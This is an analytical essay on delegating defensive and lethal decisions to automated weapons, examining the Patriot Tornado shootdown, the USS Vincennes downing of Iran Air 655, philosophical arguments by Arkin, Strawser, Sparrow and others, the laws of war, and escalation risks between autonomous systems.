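Patriot batteries fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

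The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer were based on such missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq had. The criteria were so broad that the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait.

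Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's equipment for answering an electronic "friend or foe" signal had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers could see little of the wider airspace.

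The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing two allies. A human was in the loop, but the rules and training had led a competent crew to make the wrong decision. The army had trained these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

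The testing premise failed even though the army had tested Patriot and found the fault. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes a series of tests in which Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct this fault, and the crews' training did not cover it. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

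American Patriots made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so the two mistakes mean that 18% of engagements hit a friendly aircraft. The system looks much more reliable when the mistakes are compared with the roughly 41,000 missions coalition aircraft flew, a rate of about one per 20,000 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft would have been 0.2%. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

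The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that a soldier who accepts the computer's recommendation without question does not really control it. The Tornado's case supports both points, because an extra minute would probably have saved the aircraft, and a crew that knew Patriot could confuse a jet with a missile might also have saved it.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues give the usual account, that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

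The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. In his review of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment". The data from Aegis was correct. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and sending a type of transponder code that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too.

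The mistake began when a crew member picked up a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal appeared only briefly and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. His equipment did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, so he could have been reading a signal from the wrong place. He announced an F-14, and most of the others accepted his report. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

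Another crew member then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that under stress he had rejected information that did not fit the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own screen. The large display the captain was watching could not show altitude. Crowe repeated the error in the first official account, describing the airliner as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

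About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the order to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The people who needed the altitude had enough time to read it from a screen but were not looking at it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought a correct report would probably not have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

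Comparing expected deaths shows how much the decision to fire depended on identifying the aircraft. In 1987, an Iraqi attack on another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, killed 37 sailors. If an attack would kill the same number (*L* = 37) and the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire only when the chance of an attack is above 89%. If the only other possibility is a harmless F-14 with a crew of two, the threshold is 5%. By ruling out an airliner too early, the crew made firing look reasonable on much weaker evidence.

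Whether a fully automatic ship would have spared Flight 655 depends on the rule it followed. One automatic rule on Vincennes labelled unidentified aircraft as presumed enemies if they flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner met neither condition, since it was below 14,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots. But under American guidance in the region, crews were to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a weapon that fired on that label would have attacked the airliner. The crew had put the ship's one working Phalanx in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it could not shoot without a further human decision.

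The Vincennes case is a good argument for showing people the machine's measurements clearly and requiring them to check those measurements before firing. It is a weaker argument for delegating the decision to the machine, because Aegis had measured the aircraft's altitude correctly but had not identified the aircraft.

### Where defence becomes attack

The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers only those that select objects, not people, as targets. This restricts what the software searches for, but it cannot guarantee what the weapon hits. For example, a Patriot system's computer was searching for missiles when it selected a jet with two people aboard.

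In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as an American army officer in Afghanistan to oppose autonomous weapons in close ground combat. He allows that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse their sensors. The distinction is sensible, but the sky can be confusing too. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to base, and civilian air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf in 1988. The deciding factor is whether people are likely to be in the area, which can change from one hour to the next.

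Striking back at the attacker is even harder to call protective. The US Army adapted Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. According to NavWeaps, the complete system the army sent to Iraq in 2005 also located where a round came from and sent an armed drone to kill whoever had fired it. NavWeaps does not specify whether a person approved the drone's strike. Destroying the round in flight can meet all four premises, but killing the mortar crew fails the premise about objects, raises the separate moral question of machines killing people, and endangers anyone living near the launch site.

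Speed still has some value when striking back at the attackers. Suppose a mortar crew fires 12 rounds over two minutes and the defensive gun stops 80% of them, so 2.4 rounds get through on average. An automatic strike on the crew after one minute would reduce this to 1.2. If a person needed another 30 seconds to approve the strike, it would be 1.8. Waiting for approval would let through 0.6 more rounds on average, which the defenders can weigh against the chance that the mortar is in somebody's garden, where a strike could harm civilians.

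In cyber defence, the equivalent of a counter-strike is damaging the computer from which an attack seems to come. Attackers often work through machines they have broken into, so the damaged computer may belong to a clinic or a school. Suspending an account on the defender's own network is easy to reverse and affects a system the defender understands. Wiping a server on someone else's network may be hard to reverse, may affect a system the defender doesn't understand, and could set off a further automatic response.

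More decisions can also count as protective when the threat is a prediction. After the attack on Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received clearer authority to fire at signs of hostile intent without waiting for the other side to shoot first. Radar can measure whether a missile is heading for a ship, but somebody has to infer what a pilot intends. Vincennes had also entered Iranian waters during its fight with the gunboats. A force that moves closer to danger shortens its own warning time, which its commanders could then cite as a reason to delegate.

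A workable rule is to let machines stop an object or connection that is already causing harm, but to require human approval for any action against its source. The attacker may then be able to try again while a person decides.

### What the limits cost

Four limits keep the case for delegating protective decisions sound, and each reduces performance somewhat. One is a bounded area, which keeps an automatic weapon away from places where people are likely to be. If Phalanx holds its fire until a missile is 3,600 metres away, the ship loses the 18 seconds the missile took to close from 9,100 metres, and with them a chance to engage it earlier with a longer-range weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would bound the area in another way. But Crowe pointed out in his review of the Vincennes case that an enemy can use a corridor too.

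A bounded period means using automatic mode only when an attack is likely. A ship that switches it on for two hours in a dangerous strait exposes passing aircraft to it for a twelfth of the day. If an attack comes at another time, the crew must first notice the missile and switch modes. If that takes 10 seconds, they lose a third of the 30 seconds in the table.

Restricting a weapon to objects requires narrow criteria. The British board wanted Patriot's criteria to reflect the missiles Iraq was known to have, which would have made a jet less likely to match but might have let an unfamiliar missile through. Another possible criterion is speed. A rule that ignored everything slower than 900 km/h would have spared Flight 655, which was flying at about 700 km/h, and would still have caught the Houthi missile, but it would also ignore every Shahed drone.

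An operator who can stop the weapon will sometimes stop it by mistake. Suppose a gun destroys 90% of incoming missiles and its operator mistakenly halts one engagement in 20. The gun then destroys 85.5%, so four or five more missiles in every hundred get through. Over Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, that would have been a small loss of protection in exchange for an operator who could recognise a Tornado. It would matter much more to a ship under heavy missile attack with no other aircraft nearby.

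## Delegating decisions to kill

A machine can shoot down a missile without killing anyone, but a machine that selects soldiers as its targets kills people even when it works perfectly. Some objections to such weapons are that they might kill the wrong people more often than soldiers do, while others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Frightened soldiers and obedient machines

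Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has partly funded, made the best-known case for delegation in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers in combat often break the laws of war.
2. Engineers could build machines that would break them less often in the same situations.
3. If two ways of fighting are equally effective, an army should choose the one that wrongs fewer civilians.
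4. Armies should therefore use such machines once they exist.

To support premise 1, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that they should treat all civilians as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. These attitudes are alarming, but "mistreated" here meant hitting or kicking a civilian or needlessly damaging property. Most of that happens when soldiers search houses and guard checkpoints, and a weapon that decides whom to shoot would not take over that work.

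Premise 2 is the contested one, and Arkin gives six reasons to believe it. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It can have better sensors than a person, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who distorted new information to fit what they expected. It can combine more sources of information in less time, and it can record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

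Most of these advantages do not require delegation. Better sensors can inform a person, and a machine can report a crime without authority to fire. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger either, and can also wait before firing. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a well-informed person at a safe distance, and the machine's advantage over that person is much smaller than its advantage over a frightened soldier.

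Soldiers can also be reluctant to kill, a weakness that protects people. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at the enemy although 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, but if many soldiers really are reluctant to kill, replacing them with machines would remove that restraint along with their anger. A machine would also massacre a village if its owners programmed it to, so Arkin's argument depends on the people in charge wanting to obey the law.

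In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He expected machines to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". He opposed an immediate ban but supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. His argument is a good reason to do the research, but he did not offer it as a reason to deploy the weapons yet.

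### Sparing one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies fighting a just war have a duty to use remotely piloted drones when these work as well as crewed aircraft. He based this on a "principle of unnecessary risk". Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would be:

1. An army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death that it can avoid while still doing the job.
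2. Autonomous weapons would reduce that risk.
3. They would do the job as well as soldiers, and obey the laws of war as well.
4. The army should therefore use them, unless a stronger moral reason forbids it.

Strawser himself rejects this extension because he thinks the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override the duty. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he told the University of Connecticut's magazine in *Zeroing in on Drones*. Another philosopher, Erich Riesen, accepts the extension in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published by the American Philosophical Association.

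Premise 2 has an obvious problem, since a pilot who controls a drone from a bunker in Nevada is already physically safe. Riesen answers that armies should also protect soldiers from trauma and from the guilt of killing wrongly. He thinks the badness of guilt, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount, so it is better to spread it among many people. If the badness were the square of the amount, one person with 100 units of guilt would suffer 10,000 units of harm, while 100 people with one unit each would suffer 100 in total. He would rather have designers, testers and officials share the blame for a wrongful death than have one young soldier carry it all.

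But fear of guilt also makes people careful. When the blame is spread, the people who approve and launch a machine each have less to lose if it kills the wrong person, so they may take less care. Riesen replies that spreading the blame cannot change how a machine behaves, but this does not address how it changes the behavior of those people.

The argument is stronger where soldiers' lives are at stake, as with Ukraine's drone pilots. But much of the protection autonomy gives them comes from drones that navigate by themselves and then follow a target a person has picked, so pilots can get it without letting the drone choose the target.

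Protecting soldiers might also move the danger onto civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use an example to show when this would be unfair. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means about 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. This leaves 11 deaths, but it sacrifices a minority for everyone else. A third policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million, which leaves 10 deaths and makes nobody worse off.

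Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble this last policy, with one side's soldiers out of danger and the other side's civilians safer than before. They require that enemy civilians face less risk than they would from a human army, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. The argument about protecting soldiers therefore depends on Arkin's premise that machines would wrong fewer civilians.

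Removing soldiers from danger also weakens the reason for killing the enemy. Soldiers often have to kill because trying to capture or disable someone would risk their own lives, and a machine has no life to lose. Riesen himself makes this point and cites a proposal for machines that would target weapons instead of the people holding them. The duty to protect one's own soldiers is therefore a better argument for sending machines than for letting them kill.

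### Necessity

The argument that governments find hardest to resist is about losing:

1. A side that waits for human approval will lose to a side that does not.
2. The enemy will not wait.
3. Losing would be worse than the harm that delegation causes.
4. A country must therefore delegate.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow foresaw this pressure in *Killer Robots* (2007). He expected that combat would become too fast for people and that enemies would attack the radio links between weapons and their operators. Once one country could fight without human oversight, he wrote, every other would have "a powerful incentive" to do the same. He meant this as a warning that promises of human oversight might not last, not as a reason to drop oversight.

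The argument depends on factual claims about speed and rivals' conduct, not on any claim that machines are good at deciding whom to kill or that it is permissible to let them. The evidence for both factual claims is thin so far. The speed of decisions probably did not limit most of the Iran campaign, and operators still seem to choose the targets of most Russian drones. To be convincing, proponents would have to name a type of weapon and an enemy, then show that requiring human approval is losing fights and that the enemy has stopped requiring it.

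Premise 3 is also hard to limit to delegation. If the danger of losing justifies delegation, it could also justify using poison gas or shooting prisoners whenever doing so would help a side win. The laws of war forbid some methods even to a side that is losing.

A defender of the argument can reply that no country will keep such a rule if its enemies ignore it. Simpson and Müller point out that many countries gave up anti-personnel landmines under a 1997 treaty, even though others might have kept using them. That example is weaker now that Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Countries can therefore follow such a rule for decades and still abandon it when a dangerous neighbour does not follow it.

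### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Sparrow's main argument is about responsibility. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. He argues that nobody could fairly answer for it:

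1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The designers cannot, because a machine that learns may do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so an army may not use such a weapon.

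Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine's decision causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that somebody answers for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who decided and why.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible when an ordinary weapon, such as an artillery shell, goes astray. The responsibility gap arises only when a machine's choices are its own in a much stronger sense than the Pentagon's definition requires. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that even the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the petrol station and the gas tanks as targets.

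Simpson and Müller reject premise 3. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller reply that we readily blame the commander. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a deadly task to someone unfit for it is negligent, like someone who hands car keys to a learner and walks away. This reply is convincing. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has a reason not to launch it, and should not be able to use that unpredictability as an excuse afterwards.

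They then divide the blame as engineers do for a bridge. A public authority sets a "tolerance level", the reliability the weapon must achieve. Engineers must build it to that standard, and commanders must use it only in the conditions it was built for. A standard might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. If a type of weapon then attacks 2,000 combatants and 60 non-combatants, somebody probably set the standard badly, built the weapon badly or misused it. If it attacks 2,000 combatants and 20 non-combatants, it has met the standard, and there may be nobody to blame for those 20 attacks.

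Simpson and Müller concede that this leaves a smaller gap. They compare it to the collapse of a sound bridge in a flood that comes once in 300 years. Nobody is at fault, but the owner of a technology may still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect.

Product liability law similarly makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. This would give weapon makers a reason to test their weapons thoroughly. But Sparrow notes that a manufacturer can shift responsibility to the buyer by disclosing the weapon's limits. American law also shields many military contractors that build to government specifications and warn the government of known dangers. Compensation is also a poor response to an act that would be a war crime if a person had committed it.

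Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens offer another solution in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because that person has volunteered. It would also make them think harder before a launch. The danger is that a government would find a willing volunteer and then take fewer precautions itself.

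The gap is wider in criminal law. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits machines badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander's own attack was criminal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that such prosecutions will rarely succeed because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. When jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people did before the launch can count against them, and often nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. He wants states to face enforceable obligations and companies to be liable for the weapons they build.

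Carelessness can still have legal consequences. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers intended to hit civilians or knowingly accepted the risk, although failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. A commander who sends drones into an unchecked area could therefore face a strong case. It seems fair that a commander who checked carefully but still hit civilians would not.

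### When the nearest person takes the blame

Real accidents suggest that people usually find someone to blame, but that it may be the wrong person, which is a different problem from the one Sparrow feared. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to absorb a crash. The operator takes the blame, even with little control over the system, and so protects the system's reputation.

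In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the operators were relying on an indirect reading that was wrong. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She may well have deserved some of the blame, but she had not designed the car or decided how Uber would test it.

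Elish's argument is a problem for proposals to close the responsibility gap by requiring a person to approve each strike. An officer who has 20 seconds and a summary written by software would be easy to blame for a wrongful strike but would do little to prevent it. The requirement is fair only if the officer has the time, information and competence to judge the strike and the freedom to refuse it.

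### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, object to machine killing even when the target is lawful. Their arguments differ in detail, but they share this core:

1. Killing people respects their dignity only if someone who understands the value of a life has considered whether to take theirs.
2. A machine cannot understand the value of a life.
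3. When a machine selects the target, no person has considered that particular death.
4. Killing by an autonomous weapon therefore violates the victim's dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

The standard reply is that artillery also kills without anyone deliberating about each death. A crew that shells a line of trees does not know who is there. If premise 1 is true, much of ordinary warfare violates human dignity, and autonomous weapons are not special in this respect.

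Defenders can answer that an officer at least decided to shell those trees at that moment. This makes shelling different from using a machine that roams for a week, but much less different from using a munition that searches an empty valley for ten minutes. Dignity would then be a reason to limit how long and how far a weapon may search rather than to forbid it.

A better answer is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people. It may pick out one man in a group because he matches a pattern, and pass over the man next to him. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, worries that AI reduces people to data points. He reports that the United Nations and the Red Cross have warned of "crossing a moral red line" with weapons that target humans autonomously. This objection explains why a machine that targets people seems worse than one that targets tanks, even though people die in both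 cases. But it also applies to an officer who approves a name from Lavender's list because a score is high, so it does not separate machines from people as clearly as Asaro and Heyns want.

The dignity argument is hardest to defend to the civilians it is meant to protect. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a town and machines would wrongly kill 10. Someone who insists on soldiers must tell the town to accept ten more deaths so that a person considers each one. Most families would probably prefer the machines. So for civilians, dignity could decide the matter only if soldiers and machines were about equally accurate. The argument is stronger for enemy soldiers, because the machine kills them on purpose and they gain nothing from its accuracy.

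### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Strawser joined two other philosophers, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, to explain why autonomous weapons would be wrong in principle. One part of their case is that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules that a programmer could write down. The other part concerns motives:

1. It is wrong to kill in war, or at least worse, if the killing is not done for the right reasons.
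2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. It is therefore wrong, or at least worse, to leave the killing to a machine, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would.

A man might join a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members, yet obey every order and shoot only lawful targets. Many people would still think it wrong to send him if another soldier were available, which suggests that reasons matter as well as results.

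The example supports premise 1 less than it seems. The man is disturbing because he has a bad motive, while a machine has no motive. He might also start killing unlawfully when nobody is watching. If an army could be certain that he never would, the objection to sending him would be weaker.

Riesen denies that the machine is the one acting. On his view, an autonomous weapon is equipment that carries out judgments people made earlier, such as what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, so the relevant reasons are those people's. Whether the weapon does this reliably has to be tested and can't be settled by philosophical argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the argument Riesen opposes, as well as Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

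This reply is strong when people have specified the target closely. It weakens as the machine decides more for itself, because people's earlier judgments then explain less of what happens. Davidovic makes the same complaint about AI agents that turn a commander's intention into goals of their own.

Driverless cars are a further problem for the argument. A car that brakes for a child does not act out of concern for the child, and few people think this makes driverless cars wrong. A critic can reply that cars are not supposed to kill anyone, but then the objection depends on the killing and only a little on the missing motive.

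### What the laws of war require

The legal argument rests on three duties. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing what is feasible to check the target, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker fulfils these duties.
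2. Fulfilling them takes human judgment about the particular situation.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks without that judgment.
4. Attacks by autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful.

The critics' case for premise 2 is strongest when the target is a person. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot pick up the subtle clues that reveal people's intentions. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a police officer, while a warship at sea is much easier to identify.

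Proportionality is harder to automate because the value of a target depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal before an enemy retreat and nothing afterwards. A commander can avoid the problem by giving the machine a simpler rule, such as never attacking when anyone is within 100 metres of the target.

Premise 3 assumes that the judgment must come at the moment of attack. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* sets out the opposing view, that commanders decide when to use autonomous weapons and which kinds to use, and remain responsible for judging proportionality. This view is reasonable if little can change between the launch and the strike. But if a bus stops beside a tank after launch, the commander's judgment is out of date, and the commander cannot send a new one to a weapon without a communications link.

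Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that nobody can fully predict how a weapon that learns will behave, so its users cannot foresee its effects as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on such unpredictable weapons. This objection is sound, but it does not apply to a weapon whose software stays fixed after testing.

People can also break the law by choosing unlawful targets, even if the weapon is perfectly accurate. Moffett thinks the Zaporizhzhia attack was probably a war crime because its planners treated every fuel canister as a target.

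The legal argument therefore rules out many uses of autonomous weapons, but not the weapons altogether. Sparrow similarly accepted in *Robots and respect* that the case for letting machines select targets in narrowly restricted settings is stronger than many critics allow, but he still objected that such weapons fail to respect their victims.

### Which objections could better technology answer?

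Davidovic lists four purposes people have in mind when they ask for human judgment: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. Better machines could directly improve safety, but they would do much less for the other three.

| Objection | Could better technology answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machines make too many mistakes | Yes |
| They cannot recognise civilians or people surrendering | Yes, though it would be hard to prove |
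| They cannot judge proportionality | Perhaps, in simple surroundings |
| Nobody answers for wrongful deaths | Partly, by keeping better records, but the law must decide who answers |
| They violate the victim's dignity | No |
| They cannot act for the right reasons | No, unless a machine became a moral agent |

Sparrow points out a problem with the exception in the last row. If a machine could truly suffer and take the blame, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to die in a soldier's place.

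Amodei's refusal in February 2026 belongs in the first row, because his objection was that current systems were not reliable enough. Anthropic was still fighting the resulting penalty in court in October, which suggests it had not changed its position. A campaigner who accepts the dignity argument could support Anthropic's refusal now and oppose the company later if it decided its models had become reliable enough.

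CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns that any rule based on current technology will have trouble keeping up as the technology changes. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons as unreliable should therefore specify a test that a weapon would have to pass. If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a mistake, its testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it would wrongly attack fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering soldiers, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials with no failures. Even that result might not hold in combat, because real enemies would behave in ways that the trials did not include.

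### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ramos uses his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009 his platoon of Rangers, an elite US Army force, had been fighting in the mountains of Khost for 20 hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

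This is strange evidence for keeping a person in charge, and Arkin could cite it for his side, since a trained and careful person made the decision and got it wrong. Everyone was exhausted and expecting an attack, and people in that state tend to see what they expect. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, because the snipers and the gunners were watching for the same enemy.

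All the information available to Ramos favored firing, so software that relied on it would probably have recommended firing too. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is an argument for a decision-support system that leaves the decision to a person.

Ramos's own judgment did add accountability after the shooting. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The wounded men knew who had given the order, and Ramos could explain why he gave it. Sparrow thinks we owe this accountability to everyone a weapon harms, and making the weapon more accurate would not provide it.

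Ramos also argues that people understand scenes that machines only match to patterns. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context to tell which. This may be true of how people decide, but we would have to compare their errors with a machine's to know whether they decide better. His own case shows that judgment can fail even with experience and good equipment.

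### A soldier who may be surrendering

Suppose a commander authorizes a drone to attack military vehicles in an area that all civilians have left. Jamming then cuts the drone's radio link. The drone finds an army truck, and a soldier climbs out and stands beside it with his hands up. The truck is still a lawful target, but the explosion would kill the soldier, and the law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered.

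Clearing the area has solved most of the problem of proportionality, which concerns harm to civilians, but not the problem of distinction, because a soldier can become protected in a second by raising his hands in surrender. Restricting the drone to vehicle targets does not help either, since the drone may not detect the surrendering soldier at all.

In 1991 Iraqi troops signalled their surrender to an American surveillance drone. This worked because people were watching the drone's video, but nobody is watching in this case.

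Arkin's argument has some force in this case. The drone is in no danger from the soldier, so it could circle and look again, while a frightened infantryman might shoot. But Arkin himself listed recognizing people who are out of the fight as an unsolved problem. The duty to protect one's own soldiers gives no reason to strike, since none of them is at risk. Military necessity gives only a weak reason, because one escaped truck will rarely decide a battle.

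The comparison with artillery weakens the case for the drone, because a gunner several kilometres away cannot see raised hands, while the drone's camera may have recorded them. A human pilot who saw that image would not have fired, but no person will look at it before the strike. If software that could recognise the gesture is available and practical to install, the duty of precaution is a strong reason to require it.

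The commander knew that soldiers sometimes surrender. If he launched a drone that could not recognise surrender or avoid people standing outside, he was negligent and is morally responsible. If the drone had a well-tested safeguard that failed, Simpson and Müller would say that perhaps nobody is to blame. A court might be unable to tell which had happened, because the drone would have destroyed its recording along with itself.

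A safeguard that spares more surrendering soldiers can also prevent more lawful attacks. Suppose the drones meet 1,000 trucks, and 100 of them have a soldier standing outside. Twenty of these soldiers are surrendering. Calling off every attack when anyone is outside would spare all 20 but give up 80 lawful attacks. With software that recognised 90% of surrenders and mistook 10% of the other soldiers for surrendering ones, the drones would give up only eight lawful attacks but kill two soldiers who had surrendered.

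The strict rule is better while nobody can show that the software works, because losing 80 of 980 lawful attacks is acceptable. But the enemy would soon learn to keep a man outside every truck, which is legal, unlike pretending to surrender in order to attack. The strict rule would then protect every truck, and the commander would need a drone whose pilot could see the man, such as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt.

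## Escalation when autonomous systems face each other

A commander can test a drone before deploying it, but nobody can fully test how it will behave against an enemy's machines, because each side keeps its software secret and each machine's next action depends on what the other has just done. Two systems that both work as designed can therefore produce an outcome neither side wants.

### How a small clash can grow

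Suppose two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats, and both program their boats to answer an attack with 20% more force than they received, to discourage further attacks. Then a rudder jams and one boat rams a boat from the other navy. The damaged boat's software classifies the collision as an attack and replies, and the first boat replies to what is now a real attack. Although nothing but the rudder has failed, the force is about six times its starting level after 10 replies and about 38 times after 20. If both navies had set the reply at 80% of the force received, the force would have fallen to about a tenth of its starting level after 10 replies.

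The speed of replies determines whether anyone can intervene, though it does not change these figures. If a person takes an hour to order each reply, 20 replies take most of a day, which leaves time to phone the other navy and ask what happened. Software that replies within a second completes the same exchange in 20 seconds.

Rare errors also matter more when machines respond to them automatically. If each boat wrongly detects an attack once every 10,000 hours, 100 boats will produce about seven false alarms a month. People deciding how to respond can investigate each alarm first, whereas an automatic response to any of them could start a battle.

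CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions "flash wars" among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI. The phrase echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

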